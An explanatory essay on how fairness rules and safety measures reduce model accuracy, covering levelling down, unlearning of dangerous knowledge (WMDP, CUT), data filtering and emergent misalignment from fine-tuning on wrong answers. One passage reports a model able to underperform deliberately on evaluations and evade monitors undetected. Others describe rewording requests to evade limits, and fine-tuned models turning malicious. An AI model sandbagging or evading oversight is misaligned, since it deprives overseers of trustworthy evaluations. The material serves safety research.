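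*Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025), a position paper on conflicting standards for AI, cites this work as evidence that matching error rates causes a "negligible loss in overall accuracy". That claim is hard to reconcile with a lender losing a fifth of its profit. The 2016 paper shows only that the adjusted model is nearly the best of those that satisfy the rule, provided the original score was nearly the best possible. Hardt and colleagues say that the loss compared with the original model is not always small.

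One defense of fairness rules is that the lender bears the cost of the lost accuracy. Without a rule, a lender has little reason to study a small group whose repayment it predicts poorly, and good borrowers in that group go without loans. With the rule, the lender loses money until its predictions for the group improve. This argument is weaker for the disease classifier, where patients are the ones harmed by 20 missed diagnoses.

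### Withheld predictions

Many models give a probability instead of a yes or no, and users want those probabilities to be calibrated. If a model gives 100 people a 60% risk of having a disease, about 60 of them should turn out to have it. Calibration within each group matters because otherwise a doctor would have to read the same number differently for patients from different groups.

Earlier work showed that an imperfect model can't satisfy both calibration and equalised odds if the groups have different base rates. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) ask what happens if a rule equalises only one measure of error, such as the average gap between 100% and the probabilities predicted for ill people. They assume nobody can improve the predictions for the worse-served group.

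Their solution is to withhold information at random from the better-served group. With probability α, a person in that group gets the group's base rate instead of an individual prediction. If g₁ is the worse-served group's error, g₂ the better-served group's error, and g₀ the error from giving everyone in the better-served group its base rate, then

α = (g₁ − g₂) / (g₀ − g₂).

Suppose ill people in the better-served group get an average predicted risk of 90% and those in the other group get 70%, so the errors are 0.1 and 0.3. If half of the better-served group are ill, the base rate is 50% and g₀ is 0.5. Then α is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, so a randomly chosen half of the group receive a prediction of 50% whatever their test results. The predictions remain calibrated because half of the people chosen are ill. But predictions for healthy people also get worse, with their average predicted risk rising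 from 10% to 30%.

Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other method can satisfy both requirements with less error, but they call the result "fundamentally unsatisfactory". The method makes predictions strictly worse for one group and randomly selects which members of that group get a useful answer.

If the model makes a new random choice each time, a user who receives exactly the base rate can also simply ask again.

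The loss of accuracy varied a great deal in experiments by Pleiss and colleagues. In data on 906 adults from a heart disease study, with a missed illness counted as three times as bad as a false alarm, middle-aged and older people already had similar errors, so little had to change. In census data on income, equalising one type of error between men and women widened the gap in the other type and raised overall error. The method failed on COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The tool's false positive rate was so high for Black defendants that matching it would have required predictions for white defendants worse than assigning all of them their group's average reoffending rate. Pleiss and colleagues recommend collecting more data or better information about the worse-served group, which would reduce both the gap and the overall error.

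### Levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that fairness methods often level down, meaning they make groups equal by worsening results for the better-off group without helping the other. They say this happens because developers choose the most accurate model that satisfies the fairness requirement.

Mittelstadt and colleagues' explanation depends on borderline cases. A classifier that aims for accuracy flags a patient if illness is more likely than not. For someone with a 52% chance of being ill, changing the answer to "healthy" raises the chance of a mistake only from 48% to 52%. The most accurate way to reduce a gap in recall is therefore to change borderline answers in both groups, clearing some patients in the better-served group and flagging some in the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues credit a 2017 paper by Corbett-Davies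 and colleagues with proving this for calibrated models.

The disease example shows how strong the incentive can be. Suppose that in the first group, 20 of the 32 flagged patients the classifier is least certain about are ill. In the second group, finding 10 more ill patients means flagging another 50 people, and finding the next 10 means flagging another 80. A rule can require equal recall across the groups, or a recall of at least 80% in each.

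| Outcome | Ill patients found, first and second group | Missed | False alarms | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 90 and 70 | 40 | 40 | 13.3% |
| Equal recall at 70% | 70 and 70 | 60 | 28 | 14.7% |
| Equal recall at 80% | 80 and 80 | 40 | 74 | 19.0% |
| Equal recall at 90% | 90 and 90 | 20 | 150 | 28.3% |
| Minimum recall of 80% | 90 and 80 | 30 | 80 | 18.3% |

The most accurate of the table's three ways to equalise recall misses more ill patients than the other two. It spares 12 healthy people in the first group a false alarm but does not help the second group. A developer who compares models only by accuracy and the recall gap between the groups would choose it.

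Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran the introductory example for Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, on the same census income data. They had first made the example's decision trees deeper so that the models could treat groups differently. Under each of three fairness rules, results improved for the worse-off group and declined for the better-off one. They also cite a computer vision study by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most methods made recall more equal by lowering it, on average, for every group.

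Standard reports can hide such losses. If a report shows only that the gap in recall between two groups fell from 20 points to zero, readers can't tell whether recall rose in one group or fell in the other.

The moral argument against levelling down is that a missed cancer harms a patient no matter how many cancers the model misses in other groups. Equality usually matters because it improves someone's life, and levelling down doesn't directly improve anyone's. It can also be insulting. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all. This treated Black and white residents alike but showed contempt for the people who had asked to be let in.

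As an alternative, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, which require every group to reach at least a stated recall, precision or selection rate. In the disease example, a model held to a minimum recall of 80% finds 10 more ill patients in the second group, and its results for the first group don't change. Lowering recall in the first group wouldn't help the developer meet the constraint, because it doesn't depend on the gap between the groups.

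When this method was applied to the income data with a minimum selection rate, the rate for the worse-off group rose until it matched the other group's, and then both rose together. The plots use the training data because the test data made the curves noisier, so they are better evidence of how the method behaves than of how well it would work on new people.

A minimum recall can also imply an error floor. In the disease example, it raises the error rate from 13.3% to 18.3%, because finding 10 more ill patients causes 40 more false alarms. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling up usually reduces accuracy more than standard methods do for the same degree of equality. They consider the loss acceptable if a false alarm leads to an unnecessary scan and a missed case leads to an untreated cancer. But the extra scans cost money, and someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept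 for each additional case found.

### Equality for its own sake, and fixed resources

Some philosophers, known as strict egalitarians, hold that inequality is bad in itself, even when removing it helps nobody. On that view, 70% recall for both groups is better in one respect than 90% for one and 70% for the other. Few people would accept equality as the only consideration, because it would then be better for everyone in an overloaded lifeboat to drown than for one person to die to save the rest. Most egalitarians also care about how well people do, so they can value equality and still reject the 20 extra missed diagnoses.

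Levelling down can have indirect benefits. Officials in Benton County, Oregon, suspended all marriage licences until the state settled whether same-sex couples could marry, and gay residents took this as support. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that a developer could protest in a similar way by making a model equally bad for everyone, so that no company would use it until it worked for all groups. The protest works only if people know about it and the model stays out of use. If a hospital unknowingly used the worsened model, it would miss more diagnoses, and the model would not serve as a protest.

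The objection to levelling down is weaker when one group can gain only if another loses. *Resource-Constrained Fairness* (Goethals, Delaney, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) considers decisions with a fixed number of places, such as scholarships or specialist appointments. It proves that if each extra place reduces a group's harm, minimising the harm to the worst-off group equalises harm across the groups. If one group were still better off, moving a place from it to the worst-off group would reduce the greatest harm.

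In the disease example, the classifier flags 200 people. If the clinic has exactly 200 appointments, it can find more ill patients in the second group only by taking appointments from the first. Moving 24 appointments misses about 15 more ill patients in the first group and finds about 5 more in the second, which brings recall to about 75% in both groups. The clinic finds about 10 fewer ill people overall, but 5 or so people in the second group benefit. Whether that is worth it depends on how much priority the worse-off group should have. Leaving appointments empty to equalise the groups would still be levelling down.

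Goethals and colleagues also show that the loss of accuracy depends on how many places there are. If a college can admit almost everyone, changing who gets in affects few people. The same is true if one of two groups is very small. If a group makes up 3% of applicants, its members can exchange places with at most another 3%, so no more than 6% of decisions can change. Goethals and colleagues found that the loss was greatest when the number of places was close to the number of people an unconstrained model would select. Studies that test only at that point can overestimate the loss for other numbers of places.

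Adding appointments for the worse-off group is often politically easier than taking them from others. With 50 more appointments, the clinic could raise recall to 80% in the second group and keep it at 90% in the first.

### When the records are wrong

All these estimates of lost accuracy depend on the recorded outcomes being correct. If the outcomes are biased, a model can seem to become less accurate while its predictions improve.

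Suppose half of each group has a disease, but doctors have diagnosed only 30% of the second group because its members see specialists less often. A model that identified every ill person correctly would flag 50% of each group, which satisfies demographic parity. Judged against the records, it would make no errors in the first group and be wrong about 20% of the second. These error rates add up to exactly the minimum in Zhao and Gordon's bound. With groups of equal size, demographic parity would appear to lower accuracy by 10 percentage points, even though it would not make the model any less accurate at identifying who is ill. A model that matched the records perfectly would miss two out of every five ill people in the second group.

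The same bias affects tests of recall. If a tester counts only diagnosed patients as ill, a model can score 100% in the second group without finding anyone the doctors missed. Demographic parity avoids this problem because it doesn't use the true outcome. Mittelstadt and colleagues therefore suggest it for decisions such as hiring, where past records may reflect prejudice and there are no agreed right answers. They recommend equal recall where the outcomes are reliable and missed cases do most of the harm.

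But demographic parity helps only if the two groups really have the same rate of illness. If 30% of the second group are ill and the model flags 50%, the extra 20% are healthy people who may be treated needlessly. The recorded figures would be the same whether or not the true rates are equal, so someone has to investigate how doctors made the diagnoses.

Hardt and colleagues prove that a test using only scores, outcomes and races cannot always tell whether a credit score uses race directly. They construct two cases in which these three have exactly the same joint distribution. The most accurate score uses race directly in the first case, but only income, which differs by race, in the second. Equalised odds requires the same adjustment in both cases and reduces accuracy by the same amount. The lender stops using race in the first case, but in the second it has to start using race to adjust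 a score that had ignored it.

### Requirements that cost little or improve accuracy

A fairness limit can't lower the best achievable error. But developers rarely find the best possible model, so a limit may not measurably reduce accuracy and may even lead them to a more accurate model.

Dai and Xiao cite experiments on 18 real data sets in which Bell and colleagues found many models that nearly satisfied several fairness definitions at once, although no imperfect model can satisfy them all exactly when base rates differ. They also report that Rodolfa and colleagues reduced gaps in recall on several public policy tasks with almost no loss of precision, the share of flagged people who are true cases. Li and colleagues found that a fairness constraint based on cause and effect improved accuracy. Dai and Xiao conclude that demographic parity tends to reduce accuracy, while rules about error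 rates often reduce it only slightly.

That conclusion is consistent with the fairness requirements a perfect model can satisfy, and it suggests that many practical gaps are small or easy to repair, but it is less convincing as a general rule. The credit score results show that matching error rates can greatly reduce performance when a model predicts much better for one group. On COMPAS, matching even one error rate was impossible if the predictions also had to stay calibrated. Allowing a small gap also makes a large difference, as in Zhao and Gordon's bound.

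Whether fairness requirements make a model less accurate also depends on the information the model may use. Thomas and colleagues developed a Seldonian algorithm, which returns a model only if it passes a safety test. They tested the algorithm by predicting Brazilian university students' grades from their entrance exam scores. Their fairness constraint limited the difference between the average prediction errors for men and women. Standard methods tended to predict grades that were too high for men and too low for women.

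A simplified example shows how such a constraint affects accuracy. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, and men average one point higher than women on an exam, but both average the same grades at university. Within each gender, students who score one point higher on the exam get grades half a point higher on average. Exam scores have a variance of 1 within each gender, and the part of the grade that the exam can't predict also has a variance of 1.

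A model that isn't given the students' gender is most accurate when it adds 0.4 to the predicted grade for each exam point. Its mean squared error (MSE) is then 1.05, and on average its predictions are 0.2 too high for men and 0.2 too low for women. If a rule limits the difference between these average errors to 0.1 instead of 0.4, the weight on the exam has to fall from 0.4 to 0.1, and the MSE rises to 1.16. If the average errors must be equal, the model can't use the exam score, and the MSE rises to 1.25.

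If the model may use gender, it can compare each student with others of the same gender. The average error is then zero for both men and women, and the MSE falls to 1.00. The same fairness rule then doesn't reduce accuracy, and a developer who had left gender out would make the model more accurate by adding it to comply. With several exams, even a model that doesn't use gender could lose less accuracy by relying more on the exams where men and women score alike.

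## How are models made inaccurate about dangerous subjects, and how is that checked?

Some safety measures deliberately make a model less accurate about subjects where a correct answer could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system, whereas fairness rules reduce accuracy as a side effect. As with civilian GPS, a developer can't give accurate answers to the public without also giving them to an attacker.

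Developers usually train a model to refuse questions about dangerous subjects. The model still has the knowledge, though, and people keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get it to answer. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that removing the knowledge is safer, because a successful jailbreak then gives the attacker nothing useful. The case for removal is stronger for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A user can retrain such a model until it stops refusing, and the developer can't recall the copies.

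Much dangerous knowledge also has good uses. Li and colleagues warn that removing knowledge of computer security may hurt defenders as much as attackers. They think harmful knowledge is easier to separate from useful knowledge in biology. For example, a model could lose the history of weapons programmes without becoming much worse at helping people develop countermeasures.

*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) suggested restricting a future general AI's computing power and memory, or making it worse at certain tasks, so that its abilities would not exceed human ones by several orders of magnitude. Human level is a poor limit for weapons knowledge, because some humans are weapons experts. Later work has mostly tried to remove a model's knowledge of particular subjects instead of limiting its abilities in general, and to leave it as capable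 as possible at everything else.

### Four possible targets

One option for the minimum error on a dangerous subject is the error rate of random guessing, which gives 25% accuracy on a four-choice test. This is easy to check and needs no second model for comparison, but a model can know nothing about the subject and still score higher. A clever person who has never studied virology can beat 25% by ruling out implausible options. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on a widely used set of biology questions. To get a model down to 25% on that test, a developer would have to damage its ability to make sensible guesses as well as its knowledge.

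Another possible target is the accuracy of a model that never saw the dangerous material. This is close to what people mean by ignorance, and researchers use it for TOFU's invented authors, where they can retrain a small model without the biographies. Retraining a large model is very expensive, and it is hard to decide what to leave out, since facts about viruses appear in textbooks, news reports and exam questions. A model that never read a fact might also still work it out.

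A developer could instead require a new model to be no better at the subject than an older one that people have used for some time without known harm. Developers already make similar comparisons when they choose safeguards. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says the model has cyber safeguards similar to those of two earlier models because all three are much less capable at cyber tasks than its Mythos 5 model. But two models with the same test scores may not be equally dangerous. A new model might know no more about viruses than the old one and still be more useful to an attacker because it plans better or can use laboratory software. The older model may also have caused harm that nobody noticed.

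The target closest to the actual concern is that the model should give users no measurable help with a dangerous task. Testers can give two groups of people a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one, let only one group use the model, and compare the results. The weakness of this test is that it can miss real help. Suppose each group has 50 people and 20% succeed without the model. The trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 45%, but only about a 20% chance of detecting an increase to 30%, even though that would mean 50% more successes. The result also depends on who takes part, because a model that doesn't help beginners might still help a trained biologist.

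Most experiments use multiple-choice tests, which are much cheaper than trials with people. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help an attacker. They don't claim that a model with a high score could help one, since it may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

### Reading a score near 25%

A model that guesses at random on 1,000 four-choice questions has an expected score of 25%, with a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75/1,000), or 1.37 percentage points. About 95% of such models would therefore score between 22.3% and 27.7%.

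A score of 10% is 11 standard errors below the 25% expected by chance, so ignorance does not explain it. Suppose a model recognises the right answer to a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest. If it gives the answers it recognises, it scores 0.25 + 0.75k. If it avoids them, it scores 0.25 × (1 − k). A model that scores 10% by avoiding them therefore has a k of 0.6, three times the 0.2 of a model that scores 40% by giving them. A user who rules out the first model's choice and guesses among the other three options would be right 30% of the time, and one who can see the probabilities it assigns to each option might do far better.

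A model that knows nothing about the subject can also score below chance on a flawed test. If the longest of four options is right 46% of the time, a model that always avoids it and picks at random among the other three will score 18%. To deal with such shortcuts, O'Brien and colleagues dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a 1,076-question version of the test that measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, so the model can't compare the options.

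A regulator who wants proof that a model scores low has to set the limit somewhat above chance. Suppose a rule limits accuracy to 30%, and the tester accepts a 5% risk of passing a model exactly at that limit. On a test of 1,000 four-option questions, a model passes if it gets at most 275 right, and a model that guesses will pass about 97% of the time. With only 200 questions, the same rule would fail more than half of the models that guess.

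Even a score near 25%, about what guessing would produce, does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge, because this test may have failed to elicit it. Refusals don't affect the score, because Li and colleagues read which of the four answer letters the model rates most likely, regardless of what it would have written. But a model might underperform deliberately. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model can do so on an evaluation without being detected. Most of that evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so it is stronger evidence that the model can do this than that it tends to do it.

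Testers therefore also try to extract knowledge that a model may still contain. They give it worked examples, search for prompts that change its answers, examine its internal activity and train it further. As with other tests of attainable accuracy, success shows that the knowledge is there, but failure doesn't show that it is gone. O'Brien and colleagues say that other attacks could probably extract more from their models than theirs did.

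### Removing knowledge after training

Li and colleagues created the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) to give researchers a public way to measure dangerous knowledge. It cost more than $200,000 and has 4,157 four-choice questions: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on computer security and 412 on chemistry. The questions cover material that is close to dangerous knowledge or that someone would need to learn first. Experts removed anything they considered sensitive.

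Proxy questions are useful only if they track the knowledge that matters. The experts had removed 122 sensitive questions from the biology set, and Li and colleagues used these as a private test. Two models scored similarly on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is good evidence that the proxy works for those models, though both tests are multiple-choice and have the same weaknesses.

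Li and colleagues also introduced an unlearning method called Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT), an early form of the method now usually known as RMU. It changes a network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Training pushes the activations on dangerous text in a direction associated with being a novice, while keeping those on ordinary Wikipedia text close to their original values.

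The table gives the accuracy of two open models, Zephyr 7B and the larger Yi 34B, before and after CUT.

| Subject | Zephyr 7B | Yi 34B |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5% → 29.3% | 76.3% → 30.9% |
| WMDP computer security | 42.9% → 24.9% | 45.8% → 29.2% |
| College biology | 65.3% → 64.6% | 88.2% → 81.9% |
| Virology | 52.4% → 22.9% | 56.6% → 27.7% |
| Ordinary computer security | 63.0% → 50.0% | 84.0% → 46.0% |
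| All general subjects | 58.5% → 57.0% | 72.9% → 69.0% |

The scores on the dangerous subjects dropped most of the way to chance. Three older methods did much worse on Zephyr. Each left the model's biology score above 40% and reduced its general knowledge more than CUT did.

CUT was much less precise than the overall scores suggest. Zephyr's general score fell by only 1.5 points, but its score on ordinary virology fell by almost 30 and ended no better than guessing. This drop barely affects the general score because virology is only one of its 57 subjects. Yi lost 38 points on ordinary computer security, more than twice its loss on the forbidden security questions.

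Removing a harmless subject can also make a model less accurate in related ones. When Li and colleagues used CUT to remove physics from Zephyr, its accuracy in mathematics fell only from 34.6% to 33.5%, but when they removed law, its accuracy in jurisprudence fell from 71.3% to 32.4%. The damage seems to depend on how much the two subjects overlap, and a developer can't avoid it just by giving the forbidden subject a narrower name.

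One cause may be that the retain set consists of Wikipedia articles, which give the method little information about which parts of virology to keep. Li and colleagues had collected general biology papers for this purpose, but CUT worked better without them, because training on related material could teach the model the knowledge CUT was meant to remove.

They then checked the models for remaining knowledge. Simple classifiers trained on the models' activations did only slightly better than chance at picking out the right answers. An automated search for jailbreaks also failed on the unlearned Yi model after 2,500 steps, though it had succeeded on the original in fewer than 50. That test used only two prompts, and the unlearned model answered them with gibberish.

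Further training did restore the knowledge in a third model, Mistral 7B. After applying CUT, Li and colleagues trained the model again on text about computer security, and its score on the forbidden security questions recovered. They had designed CUT for models that stay on the developer's servers, where the developer can control further training.

### Filtering before training

A developer can try to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge instead of removing it afterward. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with and without documents about dangerous biology.

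The researchers first used a language model to extract technical terms from papers on dangerous biology and build a blocklist of 6,178 terms. Any document with at least two of these terms was treated as suspect. The strong filter removed every suspect document, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a final stage that used more specialised material. The weak filter was the same in the main stage. In the final stage, it ran suspect documents through a small classifier and kept some of them based on the result.

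In one check, the blocklist caught 98% of the documents about the forbidden subject, but only 44% of the documents it caught were about that subject. The classifier reduced these false alarms, and even when O'Brien and colleagues used it in both stages, the whole filtering process took less than 1% of the computing power they used for training.

| Training data | Forbidden biology, options visible | Forbidden biology, each answer rated alone | General knowledge |
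|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Both filters brought accuracy down to chance level when the models had to rate each answer alone. When they could see all the options, the filtered models scored 34% and 35%, well above the 95% range for guessing on 868 questions, which is about 22% to 28%. By the formula above, the weak filter reduced the share of questions that a model could answer without guessing from 24% to 12%.

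Some of the remaining 12% may come from skill at comparing options, and some from the general biology that the models were allowed to learn. The experiment doesn't separate the two. But these models were trained on very little of the forbidden material and still scored above chance on one version of the test, so chance level and the level of a model that was never trained on the data are different targets.

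O'Brien and colleagues found only minor effects on general abilities. They checked the nearest permitted subjects using school and college biology, and left out virology and medical genomics because these overlap too much with the forbidden questions. That exclusion is reasonable, but CUT did the most damage to virology, so their check provides little evidence about the nearby subject most at risk.

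The main advantage of filtering was that it lasted. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia text, the filtered models' scores on forbidden biology did not rise. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on dangerous text, quickly stopped working under the same training. A company could therefore undo circuit breaking by accident when training a model on its own documents.

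The filtered models also substantially resisted deliberate attempts to teach them the subject, through 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens. They withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by methods applied after training. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the amount of text in the original training, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not much in absolute terms. They expect good training material to be harder for an attacker to get than computing power. WMDP's high cost suggests that collecting such material is expensive, but nobody knows how good the material would have to be.

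O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false information. They had another language model rewrite the dangerous papers, either with errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice or with much more drastic changes, and added the results to the training data. This gave no clear improvement over filtering alone. In many cases, it raised the filtered models' scores on the forbidden questions, perhaps because the models learned to guess better from text that sounded like biology.

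These results come from small models that were weak even without filtering, because O'Brien and colleagues stopped increasing the amount of training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the original WMDP biology test. Filtering would keep a stronger model from learning more, but that model might also be better at inferring the missing information.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Studies that filtered out toxic text found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models learn precise facts from a small share of the documents, whereas rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests needs no precise knowledge and can emerge from almost any data. The report also warns of high costs, filtering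 errors and damage to the quality of the remaining data.

### Newer methods

In two studies from 2026, researchers tried to make filtering more precise and harder to reverse. Both studies used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents. If a long history article has one paragraph about a disease, a document filter must keep or remove the whole article, while a token filter can remove only the medical part. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens did less harm to other abilities than removing documents.

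The effect grew with the size of the model. For the largest models, Rathi and Radford report a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" in medicine, meaning the filtered model was about as good at the subject as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. This is in effect another form of the older-model target, since the developer can state how far the filter has set the model back in the subject. Imperfect labels mattered less when the models had enough training, which is encouraging because no filter labels every token correctly.

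In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further by alternating ordinary training on filtered text with steps of gradient ascent that raised the model's error on medical text. The ordinary training could repair some of the damage that gradient ascent does on its own.

To predict new medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, a one-billion-parameter model trained with this suppression needed more than 20 times as much medical text as one trained with filtering alone. Suppression also made models somewhat less accurate on the text they were meant to learn, but this trade-off improved as models got larger.

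A model that needs 20 times as much text to retrain can still catch up if someone has enough text and time. Glarou and Jaggi's figure of 20 measures how much longer retraining takes, so it can't be compared with Rathi and Radford's 7,000, which measures how far behind the model starts.

| Method | Forbidden subject | Neighbouring or permitted material | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUT, Zephyr 7B | biology 65.5% → 29.3% | virology 52.4% → 22.9% | restored in a related model |
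| Weak document filter, 6.9 billion parameters | biology 43.0% → 34.0% with options visible | general knowledge 44.9% → 44.8% | resisted 10,000 steps |
| Token filter | as if trained with 1/7,000 of the compute | less harm than a document filter | the compute figure does not measure this |
| Filter with suppression, 1 billion parameters | more text needed to learn medicine | some loss, less in larger models | over 20 times the text needed to catch up |

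### Knowledge from documents and from permitted facts

A model can use a fact it didn't learn in training if the user supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper, and tested the models with and without the summary. The filtered models had not learned the subject, but they did well when given the summary.

Circuit breaking, unlike filtering, was easy to undo with further training but made models do badly on the forbidden questions even when the prompt contained the answer. Combining the two defended against more kinds of attack than either did alone, but every combination failed when O'Brien and colleagues both trained the model further and gave it the documents.

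How much this weakness matters depends on where the document comes from. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find a useful paper with a search tool could have read it without the model. The model may still help by explaining a difficult paper or combining several of them. They also suggest that a company running a filtered model on its own servers could connect it to a restricted library for approved researchers, while other users get the model without the library.

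A model can also work out a missing fact from ones it was allowed to learn. A chemist who has never seen the boiling point of a compound can often estimate it from those of similar compounds, and a filter that removes the number leaves this method intact. WMDP's questions partly reflect this concern, because they cover the components of dangerous work as well as facts close to the final result. Removing more components makes the missing knowledge harder to rebuild but also removes more knowledge that other people need.

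The difficulty is greatest for skills such as finding security flaws in programs, which depends on understanding programs, an ability developers want their models to have. In the Sonnet 5 system card, Anthropic says that any skill the model has in cyber tasks probably comes from its general abilities and not from targeted training. If so, filtering hacking manuals out of the training data would do little to reduce that skill.

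### What developers have done with released models

At least one developer says it has tried to reduce a dangerous ability while training a model it later released. Anthropic wrote in its announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. It did not explain how it did this or how much those capabilities fell.

Anthropic also said that these capabilities were weaker than those of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it was keeping from general release. That comparison doesn't show that the experiment worked, because Opus 4.7 was the weaker model in general, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported. A more useful test would compare Opus 4.7 with a version trained without the reduction, or at least check whether its cyber scores were lower than its other abilities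 would predict. Anthropic also released the model with automatic systems that block high-risk requests.

Anthropic took a milder approach with the later Claude Opus 5: according to SecurityWeek, it avoided training the model directly on offensive cyber tasks. In Anthropic's own test, Opus 5 was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws in software but far behind at turning them into working attacks. This fits the idea that some cyber skills need only general ability while others need practice. But the two models differ in other ways too, so the missing practice may not explain the whole gap. Leaving out this training also doesn't guarantee a minimum level of error, and the next model could improve at attacks by getting better at programming.

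Some developers filter their data for other purposes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual content, and defers filters aimed at individual harms to future training. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful material, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they tested the result. Without those details, outsiders can't estimate an error floor.

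OpenAI describes a different approach for GPT-6 Astra, which it classes as its first model with a critical level of cyber capability. The protections leave the knowledge in the model and try to control who can use it. OpenAI's safety overview describes training the model to refuse harmful requests, applying stricter refusals to users it considers high-risk, and monitoring the model's actions. The overview doesn't mention any attempt to make the model worse at cyber tasks. A separate OpenAI account of the release lists refusals, classifiers that monitor for abuse, and later detection of misuse.

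## Should a limited model answer wrongly, refuse, or say that it is limited?

When someone asks a model about a restricted subject, the developer has four main options. The model can give a false answer, give a weaker answer than it is capable of without saying so, or refuse. The developer can also pass the question to a less capable model and tell the user about the switch.

Users can allow for a model's limit if they know about it. In the umbrella example, a poor forecast did harm only if the walker trusted it blindly. Navigators could allow for the error in civilian GPS because the US government had made the policy public. Someone who gets a false or silently weakened answer can't do the same.

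| Response | What an honest user can infer | What someone evading the limit can infer | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answer | nothing, without checking it | nothing, without checking it | to give false answers, if the developer trains it to |
| Silently weaker answer | nothing certain from a poor answer | whether the limit is on, after enough tests | nothing, if the limit acts only while the model runs |
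| Refusal | the request is restricted | which wordings trigger the limit | to decline, if the developer trains it to |
| Announced switch | the answer comes from a weaker model | which wordings trigger the limit | nothing, if a separate classifier makes the switch |

A visible limit is easier to evade because people can reword a request until the refusal or notice disappears, and each attempt takes only one question. If the limit is silent, they have to judge the quality of the answers. Suppose they have programming tasks with automatic tests, and the model fails 20% of them normally and 60% when the developer has weakened it. They would need about 14 tasks to tell the two apart with roughly a 5% chance of error either way. Repeating this for every wording would be a real obstacle, though not a large one for a company with its own test suite. Detecting the limit is much harder for someone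 who can't check the answers.

### Training on wrong answers

A developer could make a model give false answers by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The danger is that this also changes the model's behavior in ways the examples don't show.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code. Every answer contained a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. The model then praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers use the term emergent misalignment when narrow bad training leads to broad bad behaviour.

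Insecure code is an unusual kind of wrong answer, so Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested ordinary bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each field they generated correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers, and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set. They then asked each copy 44 questions, most of them unrelated to the training, and counted only answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

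Fine-tuning on each set of wrong answers made the model misaligned, while fine-tuning on the matching sets of correct answers did not. A model fine-tuned on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. This is a problem for using false answers as a safety measure, because the errors would have to be subtle to fool an attacker.

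Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and gets only a score for each. They rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers about health, law, cars and code. It also became misaligned in many of these cases, though it became less coherent later in training. A developer who rewarded mistakes to enforce a minimum error would be training a model in much the same way.

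### Why the damage spreads

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, each with its own direction. Of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 that had increased most and added each one's direction to the original model's activations. Ten had a strong effect on misalignment. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on text from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed the bad behaviour.

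One proposed explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice rewards any change that makes bad advice more likely, including strengthening a malicious or sarcastic character. But such a character also behaves badly in other conversations.

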